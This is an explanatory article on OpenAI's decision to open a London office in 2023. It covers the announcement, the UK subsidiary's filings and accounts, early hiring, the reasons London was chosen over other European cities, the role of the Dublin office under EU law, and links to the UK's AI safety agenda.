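# OpenAI's London office: the 2023 decision to open its first base outside the United States

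## What OpenAI announced in June 2023

On 28 June 2023, OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced an office in London, its first outside the United States. By April 2026 it employed around 200 people in the city and planned to make London its largest research hub outside the US, RTÉ reported in *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The 2023 announcement was a short web page with few facts and no opening date. Later accounts, including OpenAI's own, date the opening anywhere from May 2023 to some point in 2024.

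### OpenAI in the middle of 2023

OpenAI was founded in 2015 and is based in San Francisco. London was its first office abroad, as Asia Business Daily noted in *ChatGPT Developer OpenAI Opens First Overseas Office in London, UK*. The company released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so quietly that many employees did not notice. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, some of those who did notice bet on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

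By the following summer, OpenAI had Microsoft's backing and had raised more than $10 billion. It was also hiring quickly to try to turn costly research into a business, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Chooses London for Its First Corporate Office Outside US*.

In 2023, British ministers used the term "frontier lab", meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, for OpenAI, its American rival Anthropic, and Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in King's Cross in London. Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, called them "the frontier labs". OpenAI tended to describe itself by its stated mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The London announcement, which also promised a sales team, uses the term in half its paragraphs.

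### The text of the announcement

*Introducing OpenAI London* (OpenAI, 2023) quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, whose job covered staff and recruitment. Yoon gave most of the practical details. She said OpenAI would extend its "research and development footprint" into London and wanted to build teams in research, engineering and go-to-market, "as well as other areas". Go-to-market teams win and support customers through sales, partnerships, marketing and technical help.

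Talent was the only reason that Yoon, Altman and the company all gave. Yoon described London as "globally renowned for its rich culture and exceptional talent pool". The company also cited a "vibrant technology ecosystem" and called the city the ideal location. Altman saw a chance to "attract world-class talent and drive innovation in AGI development and policy". On policy, the announcement also promised that the London teams would work with local communities and policy makers, but OpenAI did not name any of those policy makers or describe the work.

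OpenAI's stated reasons don't explain why it picked London in particular. A company could praise the talent and culture of several European capitals in the same way, and OpenAI didn't compare London with any of them, although Altman had earlier mentioned Poland and France as possible sites. The reasons are OpenAI's own account, written to attract applicants (the page ends with a link to job openings), and they deserve the same weight as a recruitment notice.

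OpenAI gave no opening date or address for the office. It also did not say how many people it would hire, by when, or how much it would spend, so nobody could later hold it to a target. It described the office almost entirely in the future tense. The teams "will focus" on research and engineering, and Altman looked forward to the contributions the office "will make".

The words "customer" and "Europe" also do not appear in the announcement. Yoon did mention go-to-market teams, but she presented them, along with research and engineering, as part of the effort to create and promote safe AGI. We can still infer fairly safely that OpenAI wanted a base from which to sell to European businesses, because it planned to have a sales team in London. Neowin's *OpenAI's first global office will be in London, the company says* listed four London jobs from OpenAI's careers page, and two of them, account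 executive and solutions architect, were customer-facing.

Later company statements also support this. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee, dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) reported that its customers already included several large British companies, among them banks, asset managers, logistics firms and food delivery services. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) said its London go-to-market staff helped British businesses, developers and start-ups apply its tools, and ranked the UK among its top three markets for paying subscribers and for developers who build on its models. These company claims come without published figures, and they are better evidence of what the office came to do than of what Altman and Yoon intended in June 2023.

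### A subsidiary older than ChatGPT

In that July 2025 statement, OpenAI said it opened its first international office in 2023, but gave no month or address. The rest of the record makes the opening hard to date precisely, partly because OpenAI had a legal presence in Britain well before 2023.

OpenAI's British subsidiary, OpenAI UK Ltd, was incorporated on 21 September 2022, according to both Companies House, the UK's register of companies, and OpenAI's *UK Tax Strategy* (2025). ChatGPT came out exactly ten weeks later, so OpenAI did not set up the subsidiary in response to ChatGPT's success. City AM's *OpenAI*, an article about the subsidiary's accounts, wrongly places the launch of ChatGPT in September 2022.

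The subsidiary's early filings were routine. According to Companies House, it issued shares in October 2022, and in February 2023 it moved the end of its first accounting period from 30 September to 31 December 2023. It registered its line of business as research and experimental development. A foreign company may want a British subsidiary to employ someone, sign a contract or hold an asset, none of which requires an office. The incorporation therefore shows little more than that OpenAI had some British business in mind by September 2022.

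### The government's claim that the office was already open

The British government was the first to state publicly that OpenAI had an office in London, three weeks before the company's own announcement. In a press release about a planned AI safety summit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government wrote on 7 June 2023, "Last month, OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in London". That would put the opening in May 2023.

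Officials may have known something the public did not. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May, and they could well have discussed a plan for an office. But the sentence is weak evidence. It also mentions OpenAI's appointment of the British firm Faculty as a technical integration partner, and a slip of grammar makes OpenAI the company "announcing the expansion of Google Deepmind", a competitor. Whoever drafted it was combining several items of good news, and could easily have misreported a decision to open an office as an opening that had already happened.

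Sunak did not repeat the claim five days later, when he opened London Tech Week with a speech about why technology companies should choose Britain. He mentioned Google's decision to bring its AI work together in the UK, and an OpenAI office already open in London would have supported his argument just as well. Some of the press did repeat the claim. In mid-June, The Decoder reported in *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*, without giving a source, that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently established European headquarters in the UK. It may have relied on the press release.

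OpenAI's announcement does not flatly contradict the government's account, since a company can announce a "new office" a month after the first staff move in. But OpenAI wrote that it was "eager to build" its teams, which most naturally suggests that most of the office did not yet exist.

Journalists differed on whether the office was opening now or later. Digital Trends, in *OpenAI reveals location of its first international outpost*, wrote that the company was "set to open" in London, while The Decoder's headline was *OpenAI opens first international office in London*. Neither article gave an opening date. Some later statements that the office opened in mid-2023, such as the one in ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*, may be based only on the date of the announcement.

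### Where the first staff worked

OpenAI's British subsidiary reported 19 employees in its first accounts, which cover the fifteen months to 31 December 2023, according to City AM.

That number may also indicate when people started. British companies normally report staff as a monthly average over the accounting period, and an average of 19 over fifteen months amounts to 285 months of employment. If nobody had started before July 2023, the subsidiary would have needed an average of 47 or 48 staff over the second half of the year, close to the 55 it reported for 2024. That seems too many for an office that OpenAI had only just announced. Either the 19 is a count at the end of the year, or some staff were on the British payroll before 28 June. The second possibility would give the government's claim about May a little support, but it would not establish that there was an office, since people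 on a payroll can work from home.

The registered addresses of OpenAI UK Ltd are weak evidence of where OpenAI's first London office was, because a registered office is an address for official post. The subsidiary's was first at 11–12 St James's Square and, from 5 October 2023, at 50 Broadway, both in Westminster. CorpSignals, in *Openai Uk Ltd*, classes the subsidiary's address as a virtual one shared with 590 other companies. The company secretary is Vistra Cosec Limited, which Endole's *Openai UK Ltd* also connects with many unrelated firms, including a tyre seller and a defence supplier.

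On 10 November 2023 the subsidiary registered with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, again from 50 Broadway, as the ICO's *Openai UK Ltd* shows. The date fits a British operation that was starting up that autumn, but the operation could equally have started earlier and registered later.

OpenAI's announcement page also has a photograph of two people working over a laptop, with a caption that gives the location as the OpenAI London office. If the photograph was on the page on 28 June 2023, OpenAI already had some kind of office in London by then. But the photograph is undated and may have been added later.

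The first known working premises date from more than a year after the announcement. Estates Gazette's *OpenAI picks Fora's York House for first overseas HQ* reported that OpenAI was "close to a deal" for space at York House, 221 Pentonville Road, in King's Cross. Fora, the operator, runs flexible offices, which tenants can take at short notice and leave without being tied to a long lease. CREtech's *OpenAI to Establish First Overseas HQ in London's King's Cross* (2024) dates the article to 12 September 2024.

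Property and business reporters have since treated York House as OpenAI's starting point in London. Estates Gazette, in *OpenAI weighs options for post-Fora base*, called it the company's first international office, and Norman (2026), in *OpenAI alum moves into ChatGPT maker's old office in UK push*, gave the year as 2024. It may have been the first office substantial enough to attract attention in the property market. But the 19 employees of 2023 cannot have worked there if OpenAI was still negotiating for it the following September.

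The most likely explanation for the gap is that OpenAI spent its first years in London in serviced or flexible offices. In May 2026 its lawyers, Osborne Clarke (2026), announced that they had advised the company on its "first London lease", for 88,500 square feet at Regent Quarter, also in King's Cross, and called this OpenAI's first dedicated office space in the city. Estates Gazette had used the word "lease" for York House too, so the lawyers probably meant a conventional lease on space of the company's own. A team of about 20 can rent desks in a serviced office without the property press reporting it. The subsidiary's accounts are consistent with this explanation. At the end of 2023 it had only £178,823 of non-current assets, which would include any fittings and equipment it had bought to keep.

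The permanent office at Regent Quarter, with room for 544 people, is due to open in early 2027. OpenAI's claim to have opened a London office in 2023 is sound if "opened" means that it announced the office and had people on a British payroll by December. The only evidence that it had a physical office that year is the company's own statement, an undated photograph and one careless sentence from the government. It remains unclear when staff first worked from an OpenAI office in London, and in which building.

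## Why London and not Warsaw, Paris or Dublin

A month before OpenAI announced the London office, it did not appear to have settled on a city. While touring Europe in May 2023, Altman told journalists that he was looking for a site as he went. His remarks from that tour are the best evidence of why OpenAI chose London, although he often made them to people he was trying to please. OpenAI said that London had the people it wanted to hire. Some commentators suggested that London also gave the company a European base that was not subject to EU rules.

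### A tour that doubled as a site search

Altman gave Bloomberg News an interview in Warsaw on 23 May, which TIME republished. He said that his trip was partly to find a location, and that OpenAI wanted "a research and engineering office in Europe, not a regulatory one". He added that the "talent density" of any site would be key and that Poland "would be an interesting place". He did not explain the term "regulatory", but most likely meant an office that exists mainly to deal with regulators.

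The case for Poland rested largely on OpenAI's own staff. Altman appeared at the University of Warsaw with Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, and the researcher Szymon Sidor. Sidor said that in the company's early days about 10 of its 50 employees were Polish engineers, according to Polskie Radio's *OpenAI eyes Poland for new office location, praises local IT talent* (2023). Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM already had research and development centres in Poland. But OpenAI had hired its early Polish engineers without an office there, so their success was a weak reason to open one.

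Within days Altman told Politico that he would pick France if he had to choose purely on AI research talent, though he had been "super-impressed by the talent and energy everywhere". TNW's *OpenAI CEO teases European HQ ahead of fresh talks with EU* (2023) reported this and another remark from the same interview: "We really need an office in Europe." The second remark is hard to reconcile with the British government's claim that OpenAI opened its London office in May, unless Altman meant the EU when he said "Europe".

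Two months before Altman spoke in Warsaw, OpenAI already had subsidiaries in the two European countries where it would announce offices that year. It had set up the British one in September 2022, and OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* give 24 March 2023 as the date the Irish one was incorporated. A subsidiary is cheap and commits its owner to very little, but London and Dublin may have had a head start that Altman didn't mention.

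### How far talent explains the choice

Altman's remark about France, taken literally, is evidence against the talent explanation, because it implies that OpenAI would have chosen Paris if AI research talent had been the deciding factor.

Talent explains the choice of London better if it includes more than researchers. OpenAI planned to build research, engineering and go-to-market teams there, and a city can be second-best for researchers and still be the best place to hire all three. London also had Google DeepMind, based in King's Cross, the district where OpenAI later took space. In 2023 very few people anywhere had worked on AI models at the scale of OpenAI's, and many of those outside the United States worked at DeepMind's King's Cross offices. OpenAI did not mention DeepMind in its announcement, but it is reasonable to infer that DeepMind's presence mattered, because a rival's headquarters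 is an obvious place to look for experienced staff.

Altman's compliments are a poor guide to how he ranked the cities. He praised Polish engineers in Warsaw, and French researchers when he was trying to repair relations with the EU. When OpenAI later opened in Dublin, he said Ireland "blends a talented workforce with support for innovation and responsible business growth", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI shifts EU data processing to its Dublin office*. Talent was probably a real reason for choosing London, but Altman found it in every country he was considering.

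### The threat to leave the EU

The rival explanation begins with Altman's remarks in London on 24 May, the day after the Warsaw interview and the same day he met Sunak in Downing Street. The EU AI Act was still in draft. Earlier that month, members of the European Parliament had agreed on a version with new provisions aimed at tools like ChatGPT.

Altman told reporters on the sidelines of a panel at University College London that OpenAI would follow the new law if it could, but otherwise "we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He mainly objected to the draft's "high risk" category, which might cover large models such as GPT-4 and so impose additional safety requirements on the companies that make them. OpenAI had argued that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk.

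The remark was more conditional than many headlines suggested. Altman also said that OpenAI would try to comply, that there were "technical limits to what's possible", and that the law was "not inherently flawed". In Warsaw he had supported Europe's effort to lead a global approach to regulating AI companies. But he also said in London that the current draft "would be over-regulating" and that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back", which suggests that OpenAI expected to get the changes it wanted.

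EU politicians took Altman's talk of leaving Europe as a threat. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said that she and her colleagues should not let American companies blackmail them. Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian member leading the drafting, saw no "dilution happening anytime soon" and invited Altman to Parliament to make his case. Both spoke to Reuters for *ChatGPT maker's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023), which also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Altman had cancelled a visit to Brussels that week. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, said the rules "cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). He also used the word "blackmail" on Twitter, while offering companies help to prepare for the law through a voluntary "AI Pact", according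 to SiliconANGLE's *Never mind* (2023).

Altman reversed himself on Friday 26 May, two days after his original remark. He tweeted that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and had no plans to leave. Gizmodo reported that he told an audience in Paris, "We plan to comply." Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, had told Reuters that a departure was unlikely anyway, because no company could easily give up a market of nearly 500 million people.

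When OpenAI chose London a month later, some journalists connected the two events. In a section headed "In Europe, but not the EU", The Decoder argued that the office would bring OpenAI closer to lawmakers in Brussels while keeping it somewhat removed from their direct influence. OpenAI has not given EU regulation as a reason for choosing London, and the evidence for the connection is mostly the timing.

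### Why a British office could not avoid EU law

The AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, apply to companies that serve people in the EU, wherever those companies are based. An American company that offers a chatbot to users in Italy must obey both, whether its engineers work in San Francisco, London or Paris. Opening an office in London therefore did not remove any of OpenAI's obligations under these laws, though leaving the EU market, as Altman had threatened to do, would have removed most of them.

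OpenAI had good reason to know that EU regulators could act against it even if it had no office in the EU. In March 2023, when it had none, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service returned after OpenAI introduced new privacy measures.

Opening an office inside the EU can change which regulator a company mainly deals with. Without one, any national data protection authority may investigate the company, and several may do so at once. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company with its main or only EU establishment in one country gets a lead regulator there, which handles cross-border cases. The other authorities pass their files to it and cooperate. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, describes this rule. To qualify, the office has to take real decisions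 about how the company processes personal data, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*. Britain left this system along with the EU, so its data protection regulator cannot be OpenAI's lead regulator, however many people the company employs in London.

Press reports in 2023 sometimes described the AI Act as having a similar mechanism. Gizmodo, citing Politico, wrote that the Act would require OpenAI to set up in an EU country of its choice, which would then oversee it directly. Under the final Act, a general-purpose model developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there but does not need its own office. The European Commission supervises these models.

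London may still have had one modest regulatory advantage. If OpenAI had put its first European office in Paris or Warsaw, the French or Polish data protection authority might have had some claim to be its lead regulator, at least if staff there made decisions about personal data. A London office gave no EU authority that claim and left OpenAI free to choose an EU country later. It is speculation that this influenced the decision, and a purely technical office in Paris or Warsaw might not have supported such a claim anyway.

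### Dublin as the test

OpenAI announced its Dublin office on 14 September 2023, eleven weeks after the London announcement. Opening an office in an EU country so soon afterwards makes it less likely that OpenAI chose London to avoid EU jurisdiction.

The London and Dublin offices had different purposes. In Dublin, OpenAI planned to hire for operations, trust and safety, go-to-market, security engineering and legal work to "better serve the European market". Research, which came first in Yoon's list for London, was not among them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Ireland was a good place to engage with Europe on regulation and business development, and that it had workers who already knew companies like Google and Meta (Tong, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI to open Dublin office*, Reuters). He also said that tax played no role because OpenAI was not profitable. That explains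 why tax made little difference in 2023, but a company that expects profits later could still care about it.

The first vacancies included a privacy programme manager, a privacy software engineer, an associate general counsel and an Irish policy lead (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it*). This looks very much like the "regulatory" office that Altman had said in Warsaw he was not looking for. Meyer inferred that OpenAI needed an EU headquarters to handle privacy disputes in one place, and noted that the Irish regulator was "generally quite friendly to Big Tech". Kwon had mentioned regulation as an attraction of Ireland, but neither he nor the company, in its announcement, said that OpenAI was choosing its regulator.

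Kwon at first denied that Dublin would be the European headquarters. Tong reported the denial in a version of the story that listed three open jobs. Another version by Tong, apparently later, lists nine jobs, omits the denial and calls Dublin the company's "European base". Reuters may have corrected a misunderstanding, or OpenAI may have changed how it described the office. The Irish subsidiary soon took on the legal role of an EU headquarters.

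OpenAI Ireland started as OpenAI's representative in the EU for data protection, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. A representative is a point of contact, and having one does not give a company a lead regulator. On 15 February 2024 the subsidiary became the direct provider of OpenAI's services to EU users. ADVANT Nctm reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU on the same day. The amounts due to OpenAI Ireland within a year grew from €344,349 at the end of 2023 to €127.6 million at the end of 2024. Some of that may be owed by other OpenAI companies, but the increase is consistent with the subsidiary having begun to sell to customers across the EU.

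This affected complaints within weeks. Someone had complained about OpenAI to the Dutch data protection authority on 4 October 2023, three weeks after the Dublin office opened. The authority transferred the case to Ireland on 2 April 2024, according to a decision by the Data Protection Commission (2025).

In November 2024 Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training its models without a proper legal basis. It sent the Irish regulator the material on continuing infringements but kept the part of the case about infringements it considered to have ended before Ireland took over. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine, ruling that the entire case should have moved to Ireland once OpenAI had an establishment there. The court did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

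The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, but the legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape?* questions whether it can, because the conduct ended before OpenAI had any recognised establishment in Ireland. If the commentary is right, perhaps no regulator can punish OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT in Europe. The ruling gives the Dublin office a legal value that the London office could never have had, but it came almost three years after the 2023 decisions and is little evidence of what OpenAI intended then.

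In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) called Dublin its European headquarters, a title Kwon had at first rejected, and said it had more than 50 staff there. It had more than 100 by July 2026, when it promised 250 more jobs over two years (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles*). In October it promised another 200, by which time it employed more than 120 people in Ireland. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said that OpenAI had "opened our EU headquarters in Dublin three years ago" (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied AI Lab, in Dublin*), a simpler account than Kwon gave at the time.

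If OpenAI fills all 450 posts, it will have roughly 550 people in Ireland, about as many as its permanent London office has room for. The new Dublin headquarters, which OpenAI is due to occupy from December 2026, is almost the same size as the London office, at 88,000 square feet. London remains OpenAI's choice for its main research hub abroad, while Dublin's new Applied AI Lab will help customers build on OpenAI's existing models. Stan describes the lab as a deployment unit rather than a research one.

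## The first staff: policy, customers and research

OpenAI put research first when it described its plans for London, but none of the four London jobs it was advertising in June 2023 was for a researcher. Two involved working with customers, one involved dealing with the British government, and one was in security. OpenAI later built a research team in London, but there is little public evidence of who was in it during the first two years.

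### The four advertised jobs

Press reports at the time named different jobs. UKTN's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI to open London office in major UK tech boost* mentioned a UK policy and partnerships lead and a solutions architect. Estates Gazette's *OpenAI chooses London for first office outside US*, which credited the Guardian, mentioned a security engineer and a "head of UK policy", presumably the same policy job. Both outlets counted four vacancies, and the fourth was the account executive on Neowin's list.

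An account executive finds business customers and negotiates contracts with them. A solutions architect helps the customer's engineers build OpenAI's models into their products and systems. With one of each, OpenAI could sign up a British company and help it build a working product.

A later OpenAI advert on Built In London, for a similar policy job covering Ireland and the Nordic countries, gives an idea of the policy lead's work. That job involves leading the company's dealings with public officials in those countries and running campaigns on particular issues. The security engineer's work is less clear. According to a later advert reproduced in eworker.co's *OpenAI Careers and Employment* (2025), OpenAI's security team protects the company's "technology, people, and products", and one of its principles is "enabling researchers". An engineer in London might have handled security for the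 new office, or joined a global team that wanted someone on duty during the night in San Francisco.

Three of the four jobs involved meeting customers or officials, which is much easier for someone who lives in Britain. OpenAI's researchers could do most of their work from San Francisco, so it makes sense that the company advertised non-research jobs first. But the adverts show only the jobs open on one day in June. OpenAI's British subsidiary reported 19 employees in its first accounts, so most of the early staff must have been hired through other adverts or without one, and some of them may have been researchers.

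### Brittany Smith and the policy job

The policy job is the only one of the four that we can link to a named person, Brittany Smith. Her page on The Org lists her as "UK Policy & Partnerships Lead", the title in the 2023 advert. The Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge University body that connects researchers with policymakers, calls her Head of UK Policy and Partnerships. Neither page gives a start date, so she may have filled the June 2023 vacancy or taken over the job from someone else later.

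Smith had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI's main London rival, where she helped build the company's first policy and ethics research team and later led partnerships and public engagement on AI policy. She also worked on policy and government affairs elsewhere in Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, in London and San Francisco. She then became policy director of Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute that is often critical of the technology industry. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, her last job before OpenAI was at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, where she worked on a programme that supports research into beneficial AI.

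This background suggests that OpenAI wanted someone who could talk to ministers and whom academics and campaigners would also take seriously. If it had only wanted access to government, it might have hired a former politician. It did hire one in December 2025, when it appointed George Osborne, a former chancellor of the exchequer, to run "OpenAI for Countries", which works with governments on AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025) reported that he would do this global job from London. In 2024 OpenAI had also advertised in London for a *European AI Safety Policy Lead*, so its policy staff there were unlikely to deal only with Britain for long.

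### Customers before there was an office

Before OpenAI announced its London office, it could already serve British customers through Faculty, an AI firm based in the city. On 13 March 2023 Faculty announced that it had become OpenAI's first technical integration partner and its only European one (Faculty, 2023). It would help businesses choose, customise and deploy OpenAI's models. Zack Kass, OpenAI's chief customer officer, said that Faculty understood the technology and had the experience to ensure that it was "implemented successfully and safely".

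Faculty named four organisations that it was already helping to use OpenAI's tools:

- NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had worked with Faculty to create synthetic doctors' notes with an OpenAI model. It used them to study privacy risks in written medical records.
- Elastik, an education company, was building the models into its writing tools to automate marking and feedback.
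- WebMD, an American health publisher, was evaluating whether the models could summarise medical information for its editors.
- Pharmanovia, a drug company, was evaluating them as a way to help doctors and its own teams understand complex medical information.

These examples come from a press release, and Faculty did not say how much any of the four customers spent. At least two were still deciding how useful the models were, but the list shows that organisations in Britain were working with OpenAI's models more than three months before the London announcement.

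The solutions architect OpenAI advertised for in June would do work quite similar to Faculty's, so OpenAI seems to have been starting to bring some of that work in-house. OpenAI could still use Faculty for larger projects, since one architect and one account executive could not have handled many customers.

The early sales and technical staff are harder to identify than Smith, and so are the customers they won. In December 2023 OpenAI described the industries of its large British customers to the House of Lords committee but did not name the customers. In July 2025 it named NatWest, Virgin Atlantic, the British AI video company Synthesia and Oxford University as users of its technology. It did not say when they started using it or whether the London team had recruited them.

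London's commercial staff now also work on markets outside Britain. In 2026 OpenAI advertised for someone in London to lead partnerships across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, with partners including consulting firms, cloud providers and global systems integrators. The company called Europe one of its "largest and fastest-growing enterprise markets". In 2023 Faculty had been OpenAI's only European partner. Although Dublin is OpenAI's European headquarters, the company has chosen to run at least this part of its European business from London.

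### From research support to a research hub

OpenAI's first technical staff in London may have been mostly engineers who supported research. GB News' *UK set for jobs boost* reported that the London staff had focused on "software and infrastructure for AI model development" since 2023. An OpenAI job advert from spring 2024, *Frontend Engineer, Review & Training Platform (London)*, fits this description. The engineer would build tools for the platform on which OpenAI created and managed training data. Some of the data came from AI trainers, who typically write or grade examples for a model to learn from. OpenAI used the data to make its models better at following instructions and browsing the web.

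The person hired for that job would work closely with researchers, but as a software engineer. One advert and one sentence in a 2026 news report are weak evidence of what a whole office did, and neither identifies anyone who worked there. OpenAI may well have had researchers in London in 2023 and 2024 without saying so.

The record is clearer from July 2025, when OpenAI said that its London researchers and engineers were contributing to its frontier models. On 26 February 2026 it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026), about 30 researchers worked there at the time and had contributed to the GPT-5.2 model and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

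OpenAI said the London researchers would "own key components" of frontier model development. It mentioned four kinds of work: data, evaluation (testing what models can do and how they behave), alignment (making models act as people intend) and reliability. OpenAI pointed out that all four matter for safety, but they are also part of making any model good enough to sell. Another vacancy, *Researcher, Training*, suggests that the plan extends beyond these four. That researcher would join the team that produces the company's flagship models and work on their architecture and on training them more efficiently.

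As in 2023, OpenAI praised Britain's technology ecosystem, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026), but did not say how many people it would hire or how much it would spend. It also did not publish the number of researchers at its other foreign offices. If there were few, a team of 30 might already have met the target of making London its largest research hub outside the United States.

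In 2026 OpenAI was more open about competing with Google DeepMind. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, acknowledged that the company had hired from DeepMind and said it would offer pay "very competitive with what Google DeepMind is offering", according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. DeepMind employed about 2,000 people in the UK, not all of them researchers. Chen's remarks make it more plausible that DeepMind's staff helped attract OpenAI to London from the start, but he was not explaining the original decision.

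It is unclear who ran the London office in its early years, and the subsidiary's directorships do not indicate who did. Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who spoke for OpenAI about Dublin, was a director until 12 February 2024, and Robert Wu became one a month later, according to Companies House's *Filing history for OPENAI UK LTD*. Wu lives in the United States, according to Endole. By April 2026 the London site lead was Phoebe Thacker, who is also OpenAI's global head of data research programmes. Her other job is a further sign that data, the subject of the 2024 engineering advert, is one of the London office's specialities.

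### What the accounts measure

The accounts of OpenAI UK Ltd are the best evidence of how quickly the office grew. The subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, twice as many as the year before, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Other published figures count different groups of people, so they do not form a single series.

| Period or date | Number | Who is counted | Source |
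|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months to December 2023 | 19 | Employees of OpenAI UK Ltd | City AM, from the accounts |
| 2024 | 55 | Employees of OpenAI UK Ltd | City AM, from the accounts |
| July 2025 | Over 100 | OpenAI's London team | OpenAI |
| 2025 | 110 on average | Employees of OpenAI UK Ltd | Ingham, from the accounts |
| February 2026 | About 30 | Researchers in London | Tech.eu |
| April 2026 | About 200 | All OpenAI staff in London | RTÉ |

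The accounts support OpenAI's claim of July 2025, because a subsidiary that grew steadily and averaged 110 people over the year would have had about that many mid-year. They can't confirm the figure of 200, which is for a later date and may include employees of another OpenAI company. If both 2026 figures are about right, researchers made up around 15% of the London staff. The share doing technical work on models is probably higher, because OpenAI counts engineers separately.

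OpenAI UK Ltd's turnover rose from £79.2 million in 2024 to £293 million in 2025. Some of that turnover came from its parent company, which it charges for research and development, so the increase does not measure growth in British customers' spending on ChatGPT.

The subsidiary attributed the increase in turnover to the expansion of its own research and development and its sales and marketing. A business that relied on sales to customers would normally mention that they had bought more. Turnover also rose roughly in line with administrative expenses, which went from £64.6 million to £264.1 million. Both facts suggest that the parent mostly pays the subsidiary to cover its costs, plus a margin. The accounts may include some sales to outside customers, but the published totals do not show how much.

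City AM had reported the previous year's accounts under a headline about "skyrocketing" UK earnings, although the accounts did not disclose turnover. The article relied largely on the balance sheet, which showed that the subsidiary had £42.4 million in the bank at the end of 2024. But the subsidiary also owed £39.8 million to other OpenAI companies, so most of the cash could have come from inside the group.

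The subsidiary reported research and development costs of £48.2 million in 2024 and £117.8 million in 2025. If all of this falls within administrative expenses, the research and development share of those expenses fell from about three-quarters to 45%, while the remaining costs rose from roughly £16 million to £146 million. That would suggest the commercial and support side of the London office grew much faster than the technical side in the year before OpenAI announced the research hub.

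The subsidiary's staff costs more than quadrupled from £60.7 million to £258 million in 2025, while the average number of employees only doubled. The cost per employee rose from about £1.1 million to £2.3 million. Share awards made up £168 million of the 2025 total, and their cost depends partly on how investors value OpenAI, so the rise in spending overstates how quickly the team grew. The subsidiary also received a UK research and development tax credit worth £4.7 million.

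### Room for 544

OpenAI's permanent London office, announced in April 2026, will occupy two buildings at Regent Quarter, Jahn Court and the Brassworks, according to UKTN's *OpenAI secures first permanent London office* (2026). It will have room for 544 people, more than two and a half times OpenAI's London staff at the time of the announcement, but OpenAI has not promised to hire enough people to fill it.

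The new office will house more than research. Osborne Clarke, OpenAI's lawyers on the lease, listed the teams that will move in: research, engineering, customer support, integrity, enterprise, start-ups, policy, communications, marketing and sales. The list includes every kind of work that OpenAI advertised in June 2023 except security.

The lease was a large commitment for OpenAI but not unusual in London that spring. AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of office space in the city in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic took space for 800 people, about four times its London headcount. It therefore had roughly as many people in London as OpenAI, and its new space left even more room to grow.

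## The office and the UK's bid to lead on AI safety

British ministers were citing American AI companies' London offices as a national success long before those companies needed large offices there. In the five weeks before OpenAI announced its office, Rishi Sunak's government claimed a leading role for Britain in AI safety and got OpenAI and two other frontier labs to promise to let Britain study their models. There is little sign that OpenAI offered the office as part of a deal. It took about a year and a half for the promise to lead to a published test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

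### Five weeks in May and June 2023

On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, then technology secretary, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, published as the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". The three executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in funding. The statement does not mention offices or access to models.

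On 7 June, during a trip to Washington to meet President Biden, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. The UK Government's press release quoted Hassabis and Amodei in support of the summit, as well as executives from Microsoft, Palantir and Faculty, but nobody from OpenAI. It also said that OpenAI had already opened in London, which is doubtful.

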